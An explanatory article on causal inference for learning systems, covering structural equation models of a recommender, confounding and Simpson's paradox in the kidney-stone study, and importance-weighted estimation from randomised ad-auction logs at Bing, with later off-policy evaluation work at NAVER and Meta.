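# Causal analysis of learning systems: explaining their behaviour and predicting the effects of changes

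## Causal questions about learning systems and the concepts they need

Causal analysis of learning systems applies causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, to systems such as advertising auctions, recommendation feeds and language models. A learning system here is one whose behaviour depends partly on models trained on data and on the rules that turn the models' outputs into actions. The aim is to explain why such a system behaves as it does and to predict the effects of changing it.

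A typical question is whether visitors to a video site will click more if an engineer replaces the live model that scores videos for each of them. The replacement predicts clicks more accurately than the old model on last month's log (the record of the inputs the system received, what it did and what followed), but this does not settle the question. Last month's clicks were all on videos that the old model chose. The new model will choose other videos for some of the same people, and the log does not show how those people would have responded to them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) works through a similar case from the ad system of Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a more accurate click model would probably have lost both clicks and money. It would have lowered the estimates for ads in the second position on commercial searches, so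 fewer of those ads would have reached the minimum score for a prominent place. More of them would have moved to the sidebar, where fewer people click.

Most methods for learning from data assume that new cases come from the same fixed distribution as the old ones. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, attributes their failure under interventions to this assumption, because an action alters the process that generates the data. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the example of young drivers. Accident records alone can show whether 16-year-olds crash more often than 18-year-olds, but not whether raising the driving age would save lives, since the older drivers may crash less only because they have been driving longer.

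### A recommender in four equations

A structural equation model makes such questions precise. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. A small model of the video site has four variables: the visitor's interest $U$, the item shown $S$, the click $Y$ and the next training set $D$.

$$
\begin{aligned}
U &= f_U(\varepsilon_U) \\
S &= f_S(U, \varepsilon_S) \\
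Y &= f_Y(U, S, \varepsilon_Y) \\
D &= f_D(S, Y, \varepsilon_D)
\end{aligned}
$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon$ stand for everything the model leaves out. A real recommender can only infer interest from traces such as past viewing, and the second equation compresses that into one step. Hardt and Recht suggest reading a model like this as a computer program that produces data line by line, which helps in remembering that the equations have a direction. The engineer knows $f_S$ and $f_D$ because she wrote them, but nobody knows $f_U$ or $f_Y$ because, as Bottou and colleagues point out, there is no adequate documentation of how the user works.

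The causal graph diagrams these equations with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: $U \to S$, $U \to Y$, $S \to Y$, $S \to D$ and $Y \to D$. Missing arrows are also assumptions. No arrow runs from $U$ to $D$, so interest affects the training data only through what the site showed and what the visitor clicked. The click is a mediator between the item and the training set, meaning that it lies on a causal path from one to the other.

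An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others as they are. Swapping the scoring model replaces $f_S$ with some $f_S^*$. Showing everybody the same cooking video replaces the second equation with $S = \text{cooking}$, which also deletes the arrow from interest to item. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines interventions on whole policies, where a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. The new policy replaces the old one, and every other mechanism stays the same. But if visitors respond differently to a given video because the site has changed, then $f_Y$ has changed too, and a calculation that kept it fixed will be wrong.

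Some invented numbers show how far observation and intervention can come apart. Suppose half the visitors like cooking. The old model shows a cooking video to 90% of them and to 10% of the others, and gives everyone else a news clip. The click rates are these:

| | Cooking video | News clip |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor likes cooking | 30% | 20% |
| Visitor does not | 5% | 10% |

In the log, the cooking video has a click rate of 27.5%, because nine in ten of the people who saw it like cooking. The rate for the whole site is about 19%. An engineer who expects 27.5% from all users and shows everyone the video will get 17.5%, which is less than the site's original rate. In the usual notation, the logged rate is $P(Y=1 \mid S=\text{cooking})$ and the rate after the change is $P(Y=1 \mid do(S=\text{cooking}))$, where "do" means that the equation for $S$ has been replaced.

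Counterfactual questions are about how something that has already happened could have gone differently. Suppose a visitor was shown the news clip and did not click. Would this visitor have clicked on the cooking video? Hardt and Recht's procedure is to update the background variables to fit what happened, replace the equation, and then compute the outcome. Here, the missing click on the news clip lowers the probability that the visitor likes cooking from 50% to about 9%, and the probability that they would have clicked on the cooking video is about 7%. This answer also assumes that, among people with the same interest, luck with one video is independent of luck with the other. No experiment can check this assumption, because each visit shows only one of the two videos, so two models can give the same predictions for every intervention and still give different answers to a counterfactual question.

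Bottou and colleagues avoid most of that difficulty by asking only for averages. They ask how the system would have performed during data collection if it had used model $M^*$ instead of model $M$. The answer is a counterfactual estimate, which is an estimate of what the engineer would have measured if the system had been different while it was collecting the data. A randomised experiment can test such an estimate.

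Authors differ on what the equations describe, though the calculations are the same under either view. Bareinboim and colleagues place the causal mechanisms in the environment, where a true model exists whether or not anyone can observe it. Bottou and colleagues treat causation as "a reasoning model" rather than a property of the world, and they accept an untestable causal statement as a step towards a testable prediction.

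### Confounding and the kidney-stone study

In the recommender example, interest is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome that makes them vary together without one causing the other. The classic example is from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), a medical study of ways to remove kidney stones. In the study, 350 patients had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), an operation through a small puncture. Treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

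| | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open surgery | 78% (273/350) | 93% (81/87) | 73% (192/263) |
| B: keyhole operation | 83% (289/350) | 87% (234/270) | 69% (55/80) |

B looks better overall, but A did better with both small stones and large ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the group sizes explain it. Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the surgical patients had them, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. According to Bottou's post *Confounding* (2018), doctors had kept open surgery for the difficult cases. A's 78% is therefore an average over mostly hard cases, while B's 83% is over mostly easy ones.

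We can find what would have happened if all 700 patients had received the same treatment by replacing the doctors' decision with a constant. This doesn't change the mix of patients, 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones, so the results for each stone size need the same weights under both treatments.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac{357}{700}\cdot\tfrac{81}{87} + \tfrac{343}{700}\cdot\tfrac{192}{263} \approx 83.3\% \\
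\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac{357}{700}\cdot\tfrac{234}{270} + \tfrac{343}{700}\cdot\tfrac{55}{80} \approx 77.9\%
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the adjustment formula, which in general form reads

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The raw success rate has the same form, but its weights are $P(Z=z \mid X=x)$, the mix of stones among the patients who got treatment $x$. With the common weights, A moves from 4.6 points behind to 5.4 points ahead. Adjustment removes a bias but does not reduce sampling noise. The lead has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so 700 patients are too few to show with any confidence that A is the better operation.

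Splitting the patients by stone size removes the bias only if stone size is the sole confounder, that is, if the choice of operation was unrelated to prospects among patients with stones of the same size. *Confounding* suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both the choice of operation and its result. Suppose the best surgeons did most of the open operations. Part of A's lead would then be due to their skill, and splitting the patients by surgeon as well might reverse the ranking again, but the published counts don't record the surgeon.

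Splitting the data by every recorded variable can also mislead. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, while four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The arithmetic resembles the kidney stone example, but Hardt and Recht explain that department is plausibly a mediator, because gender influenced where people applied, which in turn influenced whether they got in. Splitting by department removes that route from the comparison, which is right for some questions about discrimination and wrong for others. Splitting by a common effect of two variables is worse, since it can create an association between them where none existed. In the recommender's graph, item and click both have arrows into the next training set. If the site keeps some kinds of row more readily than others,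 an analyst who studies only the rows it kept may find a pattern that the selection produced. An analyst needs the graph to choose what to adjust for, and cannot get it from the data alone.

Logs from learning systems are harder to interpret than the hospital figures. Bottou and colleagues compared two groups of 2,000 Bing result pages, one where the system gave the top ad a low estimated click probability and one where it gave a high one. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2% of the pages in the low group and 7.5% in the high group, as if a popular top ad helped the one below it. The direction reversed when the analysts split the pages by the second ad's own estimate. Where that estimate was low, the click rate was 5.1% in the low group and 4.8% in the high group. Where it was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. The likely common cause is the user's intention to buy something, which the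 logs don't record. The second ad's estimate is a rough stand-in for that intention, so the corrected figures could be misleading too.

Randomisation removes confounding, even by variables that nobody has thought of. If a coin decides between treatments A and B, the equation for the treatment contains only the coin. Stone size, the surgeon and any undiscovered illness have no arrow into the treatment, so treatment and outcome can have no common cause. Chance imbalances between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and ordinary statistical methods can estimate their likely size. The coin need not be fair, and its odds may depend on a few recorded variables if the analysis adjusts for them. This matters for software, where an engineer can add a little randomness to a decision far more easily than a hospital can.

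### Recomputing, reweighting and experimenting

Sometimes old data are enough because the engineer knows every step between the change and the measurement. To compare two image classifiers, an engineer can run both on the same labelled pictures and count the errors, because the pictures do not change in response to the classifier and the rule for scoring an error is explicit. The video engineer can likewise compute how many of last month's visitors the new model would have sent to the cooking video, but not how many would have clicked, because clicks depend on $f_Y$, which the engineer does not know.

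If the logged choices were deliberately randomised, we can predict the effect of a change without knowing the unknown function. Suppose the site had chosen between the two videos by tossing a coin. Given the click rates above, 17.5% of visitors shown the cooking video would have clicked, and 15% of those shown the news clip. A policy that shows the cooking video to a random 80% of visitors, and the news clip to the rest, would then have had a click rate of $0.8 \times 17.5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 17\%$. This calculation doesn't require a theory of why people click. Importance weighting extends it to more complex policies by weighting each logged case by how much more or less likely it would have been under the changed system.

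Reweighting requires overlap, which means that the logged system sometimes did whatever the changed system would do. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example of a clinic with no overlap. A physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 is better. If its advantage is set at ten percentage points, 40% of all patients would recover on it and 30% on treatment 1. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because those patients are too old for either treatment to work, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. Even a complete record of ages would not help, because no age group contains both treatments.

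The remaining option is a new experiment. An A/B test assigns users or requests at random to different versions of the live system, and it requires neither knowledge of $f_Y$ nor overlap with past behaviour. But engineers have to build the changed system in full, a test at Bing typically took a couple of months, and the amount of traffic limited how many tests could run. Some parties are also hard to randomise. Each ad auction involves several advertisers at once, and Bottou and colleagues judge that controlling for users and advertisers in a single experiment is probably impossible. They wanted estimates from logs mainly for the early stages of design, when an engineer has too many ideas to build them all.

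### The isolation assumption

Reweighting and A/B tests both treat visits or visitors as repeated trials of one model. This requires an isolation assumption, which says that the outcome of one trial does not affect any other trial. Bottou and colleagues borrow the term from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, and formally require the outside causes of each trial to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Without some such assumption, there is only one very large model of everything that ever happened, and one data point to fit it to.

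Isolation is a reasonable approximation for the kidney patients if we ignore what surgeons learn from one operation to the next. The recommender violates it by design, because today's clicks go into $D$, which trains the model that picks tomorrow's videos for every visitor. What a visitor sees today may also change what they want tomorrow or whether they come back. These are feedback loops, paths by which a system's actions change its own later inputs or training data. The graph can represent them without a cycle if it has a copy of its variables for each day, with arrows from Monday's $D$ to Tuesday's $S$ and from Monday's item and click to Tuesday's interest. The days are then no longer separate trials, because what happens on one day affects the next.

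This complicates the engineer's question. An estimate from last month's log describes how the new model would behave if the old model had produced all the training data and visitors had not yet adapted to the change. That is a legitimate thing to ask, and Bottou and colleagues explicitly include the condition "without incurring user or advertiser reactions" in their question. But users and advertisers will react once the system is launched. Live tests have problems too. If both versions train on a shared log, clicks gathered by the new version alter the old one. This is interference, where the treatment given to one unit changes the outcome of another. A version tested on 5% of the traffic also learns mostly from data collected by the other version, whereas after a full launch it will learn from its own.

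Since isolation holds only up to a point, Bottou and colleagues advise stating the assumption openly and tracking other quantities that would show when it fails. For ads, they suggest relevance as rated by human judges and the surplus that advertisers get from the auctions, because a change can raise revenue per page for weeks while gradually putting off the users and advertisers who produce it. A fall in either measure would be a sign that the short-run estimate is unsafe to rely on. Predicting where the system will end up requires a longer experiment or a model of how users and advertisers adapt.

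## Predicting the effect of a changed ad auction at Bing from randomised logs

Bing runs an auction to choose and price the ads on each page of search results. Its engineers often want to know how a new setting would affect clicks and revenue. Bottou and colleagues added a little randomness to the auction and used the resulting logs to estimate such effects without building and testing each change live. Their estimates rely on the isolation assumption, so they leave out how advertisers and users would later react.

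### The auction and its eight equations

An advertiser bids the most it is willing to pay for a click. When a user enters a query, Bing collects the ads whose keywords match it, and a statistical model estimates the probability of a click on each ad in each position. An ad's rank-score is its bid times this estimate, and Bing picks the arrangement with the highest total rank-score. The most prominent positions form the "mainline", and an ad can appear there only if its rank-score reaches a minimum called the reserve. Ads that fall short may still appear in the sidebar. When a user clicks an ad, the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have produced the same auction outcome.

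Changing the mainline reserve affects both what users see and what advertisers pay. Suppose two ads match a query. The first has a bid of \$2 and an estimated click probability of 5%, so its rank-score is 10 cents. The second has a bid of \$1 and an estimate of 8%, so its rank-score is 8 cents. If the reserve is 7 cents, both ads appear in the mainline. Ignoring differences between positions, the first advertiser pays \$1.60 per click, because any lower bid would rank its ad below the other one, and the second pays about 88 cents, because any lower bid would miss the reserve. If the reserve rises by 20%, to 8.4 cents, the second ad drops to the sidebar and the first advertiser's price rises to \$1.68.

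Bottou and colleagues use eight structural equations to describe one results page. Two variables, the user's intent $u$ and the advertisers' stock of ads and bids $v$, come from outside the model.

| Equation | What it produces | Do the designers know the function? |
|---|---|---|
| $x = f_1(u, \varepsilon_1)$ | the query and its context | no |
| $a = f_2(x, v, \varepsilon_2)$ | the eligible ads | yes |
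| $b = f_3(x, v, \varepsilon_3)$ | their bids | yes |
| $q = f_4(x, a, \varepsilon_4)$ | the scores: click estimates and reserves | yes |
| $s = f_5(a, q, b, \varepsilon_5)$ | the slate: which ads appear, and where | yes |
| $c = f_6(a, q, b, \varepsilon_6)$ | the price of a click on each ad | yes |
| $y = f_7(s, u, \varepsilon_7)$ | the user's clicks | no |
| $z = f_8(y, c, \varepsilon_8)$ | the revenue | yes |

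The clicks $y$ depend on the slate and the user's intent, but not directly on the scores or prices, because users see neither. Using the six functions they know, the engineers can compute exactly which ads a higher reserve would have left in the mainline for last month's queries, but not the resulting clicks, because those depend on $f_7$, which is unknown.

### What the ordinary log leaves open

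The earlier comparison of 4,000 Bing pages shows how little we can conclude from an ordinary log. The apparent benefit of a popular top ad reversed when we split the pages by the second ad's estimated click probability. If we apply the adjustment formula to the split counts, the second ad's click rate is 6.6% when the top ad's estimated click probability is high and 7.3% when it is low. The standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, slightly more than the difference, so the reversal could be due to chance.

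A longer log would reduce the noise but not the confounding, because the second ad's estimate is only a rough proxy for the user's intention. Even exact figures would not show what would happen if Bing adopted the more accurate click model from the earlier example and some second ads moved to the sidebar. The engineers could lower the reserve to compensate, but the log only covers pages that the old rules produced, so it can't show how users would respond to the resulting pages.

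### Replacing one factor of the joint distribution

Let $\omega$ stand for all the variables on one page. Under the isolation assumption, each equation contributes one conditional probability to their joint distribution:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\omega) = {} & P(u,v)\,P(x\mid u)\,P(a\mid x,v)\,P(b\mid x,v)\,P(q\mid x,a) \\
& \times P(s\mid a,q,b)\,P(c\mid a,q,b)\,P(y\mid s,u)\,P(z\mid y,c).
\end{aligned}
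$$

A new way of setting scores or reserves replaces $P(q\mid x,a)$ with some $P^*(q\mid x,a)$ and leaves the other factors alone. Call the resulting distribution $P^*(\omega)$. The expected number of clicks per page under the change is then

$$
Y^* = \int y\,P^*(\omega)\,d\omega = \int y\,w(\omega)\,P(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad w(\omega) = \frac{P^*(\omega)}{P(\omega)} = \frac{P^*(q\mid x,a)}{P(q\mid x,a)}.
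$$

Multiplying and dividing by $P(\omega)$ turns an average over pages nobody has seen into a weighted average over pages in the log. The engineers estimate it by multiplying the clicks on each logged page by the page's weight $w$ and averaging the results. Every factor that the two distributions share cancels from the ratio, including the unknown behaviour of users, $P(y\mid s,u)$. The engineers therefore need only the two rules for setting scores, which they wrote themselves.

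The denominator must not be zero where the numerator is positive, which is the overlap condition. An ordinary auction fails it, because it always computes the same reserve for the same query and ads. Bottou and colleagues therefore had the engine multiply all the mainline reserves on a page by a random number

$$
m = \rho\, e^{\sigma\varepsilon - \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1).
$$

This is a log-normal distribution with mean $\rho$, and $\sigma$ controls its width. The logarithm of $m$ is normal with mean $\mu = \ln\rho - \sigma^2/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (A footnote in the paper gives this log-mean with a plus sign, which is a slip. With $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ it would make the average multiplier 1.09 instead of 1, and the range of 0.52 to 1.74 that the paper reports for 95% of the draws fits only the minus sign.)

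To ask what would have happened with a different mean $\rho^*$ and the same $\sigma$, each page gets the weight

$$
w(m) = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\ln m-\mu)^2-(\ln m-\mu^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu^* = \ln\rho^* - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}.
$$

Bing used $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. If the engineers ask about reserves 10% higher on average, then $\rho^* = 1.1$, and the log-means are $-0.045$ and $0.050$. For a page whose multiplier was 1.5, $\ln m$ is 0.405, its squared distances from the two log-means are 0.203 and 0.126, and the weight is $e^{0.427} = 1.53$. High reserves would be more common after the change, so this page counts about one and a half times.

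If the engineers ask about doubling the reserves instead, a page with a multiplier of 2 gets a weight of about 20 and a page with a multiplier of 1 gets about 0.10. After such a change, 44% of pages would have multipliers of 2 or more, but only 0.7% of the pages in the log do. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted pages that would give the same precision. It is about 90% of the pages collected for the 10% increase and about 0.5% for the doubling.

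### Clipped weights and two confidence intervals

A few pages with very large weights can dominate the average, which makes the usual formula for a confidence interval unreliable. Bottou and colleagues therefore replace every weight at or above a ceiling $R$ with zero. They set $R$ to the fifth largest weight, although the theory requires choosing it before seeing the data.

Discarding those pages biases the estimate downwards, but the size of the bias has a limit. Unclipped weights average 1, apart from sampling error, because they turn one probability distribution into another. If the clipped weights $\bar w$ average only 0.98, then 2% of the pages in the changed system would fall in territory that the log barely covers. Suppose the quantity of interest always lies between 0 and some maximum $M$. Writing $\bar Y^*$ for the clipped expectation and $\bar W^*$ for the expected clipped weight,

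$$
\bar Y^* \;\le\; Y^* \;\le\; \bar Y^* + M\,(1-\bar W^*).
$$

This is the basis of the inner confidence interval, which represents uncertainty from too little exploration. The outer interval, $\hat Y^* \pm \epsilon_R$, represents ordinary sampling error in the estimate $\hat Y^*$ of the clipped expectation. To combine them, let $g$ be the share of the changed system's pages that the log hardly covers, estimated as one minus the average clipped weight, with a small allowance for sampling error. The range for $Y^*$ then has the limits

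$$
\text{lower} = \hat Y^* - \epsilon_R, \qquad \text{upper} = \hat Y^* + \epsilon_R + M g.
$$

Suppose the clipped estimate is 0.30 clicks per page with a sampling error of 0.01, the clipped weights average 0.98, and no page gets more than one click. Clipping then leaves out at most 0.02 clicks per page, so the true value lies between 0.29 and 0.33, ignoring the small error in the average weight. Running the same experiment for longer would reduce the sampling error, but the engineers would have to draw more multipliers from the neglected range to reduce the 0.02. They can therefore compare the two numbers to decide whether to keep running the experiment or redesign it.

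Some textbooks suggest dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of pages. Bottou and colleagues reject this for poorly explored systems, because it rescales partial coverage to 100% and so hides the missing part.

### The reserve experiment

The main experiment ran for five consecutive weeks and collected 22 million results pages with $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. To match the isolation assumption, Bing randomised individual page views regardless of who was searching, so the same person could get an altered reserve on one page and the normal one on the next. From these pages the team estimated the number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page for average reserves between half and double the usual level. Revenue was the noisiest of the three because a few highly competitive queries command high prices. The inner intervals widened sharply once the target was outside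 the range the multipliers had covered.

To check the estimates, Bing cut the mainline reserves by about 18% on a second group of pages, equal in size to the first, over the same five weeks. The measured values closely matched the estimates on all three metrics. This was a fairly easy test, since at an 18% cut the effective sample size is still about 65% of the pages collected. It supports the method in the middle of the explored range but provides little evidence about doubled reserves. It also relies on the same isolation assumption as the estimates, because the rest of Bing kept its normal reserves throughout and nobody had much reason to adapt.

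A third group ran the unmodified system, which showed what the randomisation itself cost. The random multipliers caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline ads per page, while the differences in clicks and revenue were not significant. The increase may seem odd given that the multipliers averaged exactly 1. But the log-normal distribution is lopsided, so about 56% of pages got a lower reserve than usual. More generally, if $Y_0(\rho)$ is the result with a fixed multiplier and $\nu$ is the variance of the random one, then

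$$
Y_\nu(\rho) \approx Y_0(\rho) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu\, Y_0''(\rho),
$$

so randomness shifts the average wherever the response is curved. The same formula gives a way to remove the shift. Reweighting cannot estimate the result for a fixed reserve directly, because a fixed reserve has no spread to overlap with the log. It can estimate the result at variance $\nu$ and at $2\nu$, and the combination $2Y_\nu - Y_{2\nu}$ then approximates $Y_0$.

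The engineers can use one set of logged pages to answer many questions of this kind. They could estimate the effect of a wider or narrower spread of multipliers, which helps in deciding how much randomness to use in the next experiment. They could also estimate the effect of reserves that vary with the query, since "car insurance" has far more advertising potential than "common cause principle". In that case $\rho^*$ becomes a function of the query, and the weights are calculated as before. A live test would need a separate group of users for each variant.

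### Reweighting on the ads shown

Randomising more settings lets the engineers predict the effects of more kinds of change, but the overlap shrinks quickly. If an engine draws ten independent multipliers with $\sigma = 0.3$ and the proposed change raises the mean of each by 10%, the effective sample size falls to about 36% of the log. With fifty multipliers it falls below 1%. The engineers can avoid much of this loss because many different scores lead to the same page.

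In the example with two ads, the rank-scores were 10 and 8 cents and the reserve was 7. Any multiplier below 1.14 leaves both ads in the mainline. Between 1.14 and 1.43 only the first stays there, and above 1.43 neither does. Users see the slate and never the multiplier, so a page drawn at 1.5 and a page drawn at 3 are the same page as far as clicks are concerned. The weight can therefore be the probability of the slate after the change, divided by its probability under the logged settings:

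$$
w = \frac{\Psi_{\rho^*}(m_{\text{high}})-\Psi_{\rho^*}(m_{\text{low}})}{\Psi_{\rho}(m_{\text{high}})-\Psi_{\rho}(m_{\text{low}})}.
$$

Here $\Psi_{\rho}(m)$ is the probability of drawing a multiplier below $m$ when the mean is $\rho$. The values $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the range of multipliers that would have produced the slate on the page. The engineers can find this range by rerunning the auction because they know $f_5$.

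These are the weights in the two-ad example when the question is about doubling the reserves:

| Multiplier drawn | Mainline ads | Weight based on the multiplier | Weight based on the slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | neither | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | neither | 20 | 9.2 |
| 3 | neither | 463 | 9.2 |

The page drawn at 3 no longer dominates the average, and much less clipping is needed. At Bing, reweighting the same 22 million pages on the slate visibly narrowed the inner intervals for mainline ads and clicks, and made the estimates usable over a wider range of reserves. The original analysis had already used a simple case of this idea. A page with no eligible ads gets no clicks whatever the reserve, so its weight can be 1.

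Every path in the causal graph from the intervention to the measurement must pass through the variables used for reweighting, and the engineers must know all the functions between the intervention and those variables. The slate is enough for estimating clicks but not revenue, because the scores also affect revenue through prices. In the two-ad example, multipliers of 1.2 and 1.3 produce the same slate, but the first advertiser pays \$1.68 under the former and \$1.82 under the latter. Bottou and colleagues therefore reweighted revenue on the slate together with the prices of the ads that received clicks, and found that this too improved the estimates markedly.

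### Adding a click model

The engineers also have a rough idea of $f_7$, in the form of a model that predicts clicks. They could replay the auctions under the new settings and let the model stand in for the users, but the answer would then be only as good as the model. A safer approach is to use the model for a first guess and the weighted log to correct it. Let $\zeta_i$ be the model's prediction for page $i$ as it was and $\zeta_i^*$ its prediction for the page that the changed auction would have produced. Then

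$$
Y^* \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[\,\zeta_i^* + w_i\,(y_i-\zeta_i)\,\bigr].
$$

The first term needs no weights, so it has little noise. The second uses the weights to estimate the model's average error under the changed auction. If the model is good, the differences $y_i - \zeta_i$ are smaller than the clicks themselves, so large weights add less noise.

This is the doubly robust estimator. Its defining property, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025), is that it is consistent (it approaches the truth as the data grow) if either the weights or the outcome model is accurate. At Bing the weights came from a random number generator and were known exactly, so even a poor click model could only add noise. When the analyst has to estimate the weights and gets them wrong, an accurate outcome model still makes the estimator consistent.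 If both are wrong, consistency is not guaranteed.

A click model can help only so much, because most of the variation in clicks is chance. Even a model that correctly predicted that exactly 10% of users click on a certain kind of page could not predict which ones, and using it would remove only about a tenth of the variance that the weights magnify. By contrast, replaying the auctions gives the exact number of mainline ads, because the engineers know every function up to the slate.

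A cruder predictor can be very useful for judging which of two changes is better. Click rates at Bing vary far more over the day than between two versions of the ad engine. Subtracting a prediction based only on the hour removes this shared variation. Neither change affects the time of day, so the average prediction is the same for both and cancels from the difference. Bottou and colleagues recommend always subtracting at least a constant when estimating a difference.

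### Choosing settings by their lower bound

So far the engineers have proposed a change and estimated its effect from the log. They could also have a computer search for the settings with the best estimate, but if the weights aren't clipped, the search tends to choose the wrong settings. Among thousands of candidates, some will have excellent estimates because a handful of pages with huge weights happened to get clicks.

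Bottou and colleagues maximise the clipped estimate instead. Since clipping counts the unexplored part of the distribution as zero, this selects the setting with the highest guaranteed performance, apart from sampling error. Suppose one setting has a clipped estimate of 0.30 clicks per page and full coverage. Another has 0.25 with 80% coverage, so with at most one click per page its true value could be as high as 0.45. The rule selects the first setting, and the second is a natural place to collect more data. The confidence intervals also have to hold for all candidates at once, because a search tends to select candidates whose intervals are wrong. With 100 candidates, a simple way to keep the overall risk of error at 5% is to allow each interval a risk of 0.05%.

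The team applied this to a log of 12 million pages, collected over four weeks, in which the reserve multiplier and an exponent $\alpha$ on the estimated click probability in the rank-score varied at random. An $\alpha$ below 1 gives the estimates less weight relative to the bids. For each cluster of similar queries, they looked for the pair of settings that maximised the estimated value of the ads to advertisers, subject to a limit on the average number of mainline ads over all clusters. They preferred advertiser value to revenue because maximising revenue might simply raise prices. The paper shows the estimated trade-off for one cluster but reports no live test of the chosen settings, so it is better evidence that the optimisation is feasible than that it improves the auction.

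They decided against replaying the auctions with a click model in this study because $\alpha$ is meant to compensate for errors in click estimates. A simulation built on the assumption that a click model is correct is a poor guide to how much to correct for those errors.

Bing nevertheless came to rely on simulation for much of its tuning. *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that replays logged auctions through Bing's production code and predicts the clicks with a trained model. By then the system was running more than 10,000 optimisation jobs a year. Bing used simulation partly because the auction changed too often for randomised logs to stay up to date. When another team alters a rule halfway through an experiment, the earlier data describe a system that no longer exists, but a replay can run old queries through the current code.

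Bayir and colleagues compared the two approaches over five rounds of tuning in April and May 2018, using A/B tests as the standard. These are the average errors in the predicted change of each metric, in percentage points:

| | Revenue | Mainline ads | Clicks | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, predicting the next period | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| Replay with click model, predicting the next period | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
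| Importance weighting, same period | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Replay with click model, same period | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Replay was clearly more accurate than weighting on mainline ads and prices, which the auction code determines. The two methods were about equally accurate on clicks, with weighting slightly ahead for the period the logs came from. With five rounds and no error margins, the small differences don't mean much. The weighting formula in the comparison also used the randomised settings themselves, so it lacked the gain from reweighting on the slate. Both methods were less accurate for the following period because the isolation assumption holds less well over a few weeks.

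Replay can also predict the effect of an entirely new rule, when no log contains randomised versions of it. In one such case, Genie used data from the same days as the A/B test and predicted 5.13% more mainline ads and 0.07% more clicks. The test measured increases of 4.74% and 0.14%. Genie's prediction was close for ads but only half the measured increase for clicks.

### Auction logs without deliberate randomness

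Many advertising companies have no randomised logs. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows why importance weighting fails on logs from an auction that always shows the highest-scoring ad. The logged ad had probability 1, so its weight is 1 if the new rule would also have chosen it and 0 otherwise. Every disagreement therefore counts as a page without clicks, and the estimate for the new rule can never exceed the old rule's result, however much better the new rule is. Bottou and colleagues' inner interval would reveal the problem. If the two rules agree on 90% of pages, the average weight is 0.9, and the clicks the new rule would get on the other 10% are unknown.

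Yeom and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean internet company NAVER, avoid the zeros by modelling the competition. They use the log to estimate how the highest rival score varies from auction to auction, then derive an approximate probability for each ad that won. In a two-week A/B test of two click models, their estimate got the direction of the daily difference right on 13 of 14 days (92.9%), against 11 days (78.6%) for a simpler version. Both versions had an average error of about 1.2 percentage points.

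Yeom and colleagues use variation in rival scores that was not randomised. Rival scores are high partly because the query is commercial, and people who make commercial searches click more, so the user's intention can confound the comparison again. They acknowledge that their model of the competition ignores the user and the type of ad. Their simulations confirm how much clipping matters. With raw weights the error was 356 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduced it to 20, and also clipping the weights at their 99th percentile reduced it to 5.

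At Meta, the probabilities are unknown. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that filters, auctions and business rules act after the ranking model, and that the logs do not record all of their effects. They estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish logged ad views from those that each candidate ranking model would have produced. If a view is, by the classifier's estimate, three times as likely to come from the candidate as from the log, its weight is 3.

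Malmir and colleagues tested this on five candidates that had each served live traffic, so the true click rates were available. Replay with a click model alone had an average error of 12 to 14%, and adding the doubly robust correction reduced this to about 2%. Picking the best candidate was harder, and the most successful method chose correctly in 44% of 50 random subsamples, compared with 20% for guessing. The top two candidates were so close that their estimated order flipped in 24 of the 50 subsamples, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that this set of candidates should go to an A/B test.

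They also propose a general rule for deciding when a live test is necessary. The rule is based on the share of each candidate's ad views that the log hardly covers. A live test can be skipped only if twice the largest such share, times the maximum reward, is below the loss that the company is willing to risk. This rule has the same logic and the same weakness as the inner confidence interval. In the simulations with the best overlap, the uncovered share averaged 12%, which allows for a loss of up to 0.24 clicks per view, but the actual loss from the doubly robust choice was below 0.0001. The bound is so loose because it allows the click rate on unfamiliar ads to be anything from 0 to 100%. Applied literally, the rule would require a live test for almost every candidate. A tighter bound requires an assumption about how people respond to ads that the log does not cover.

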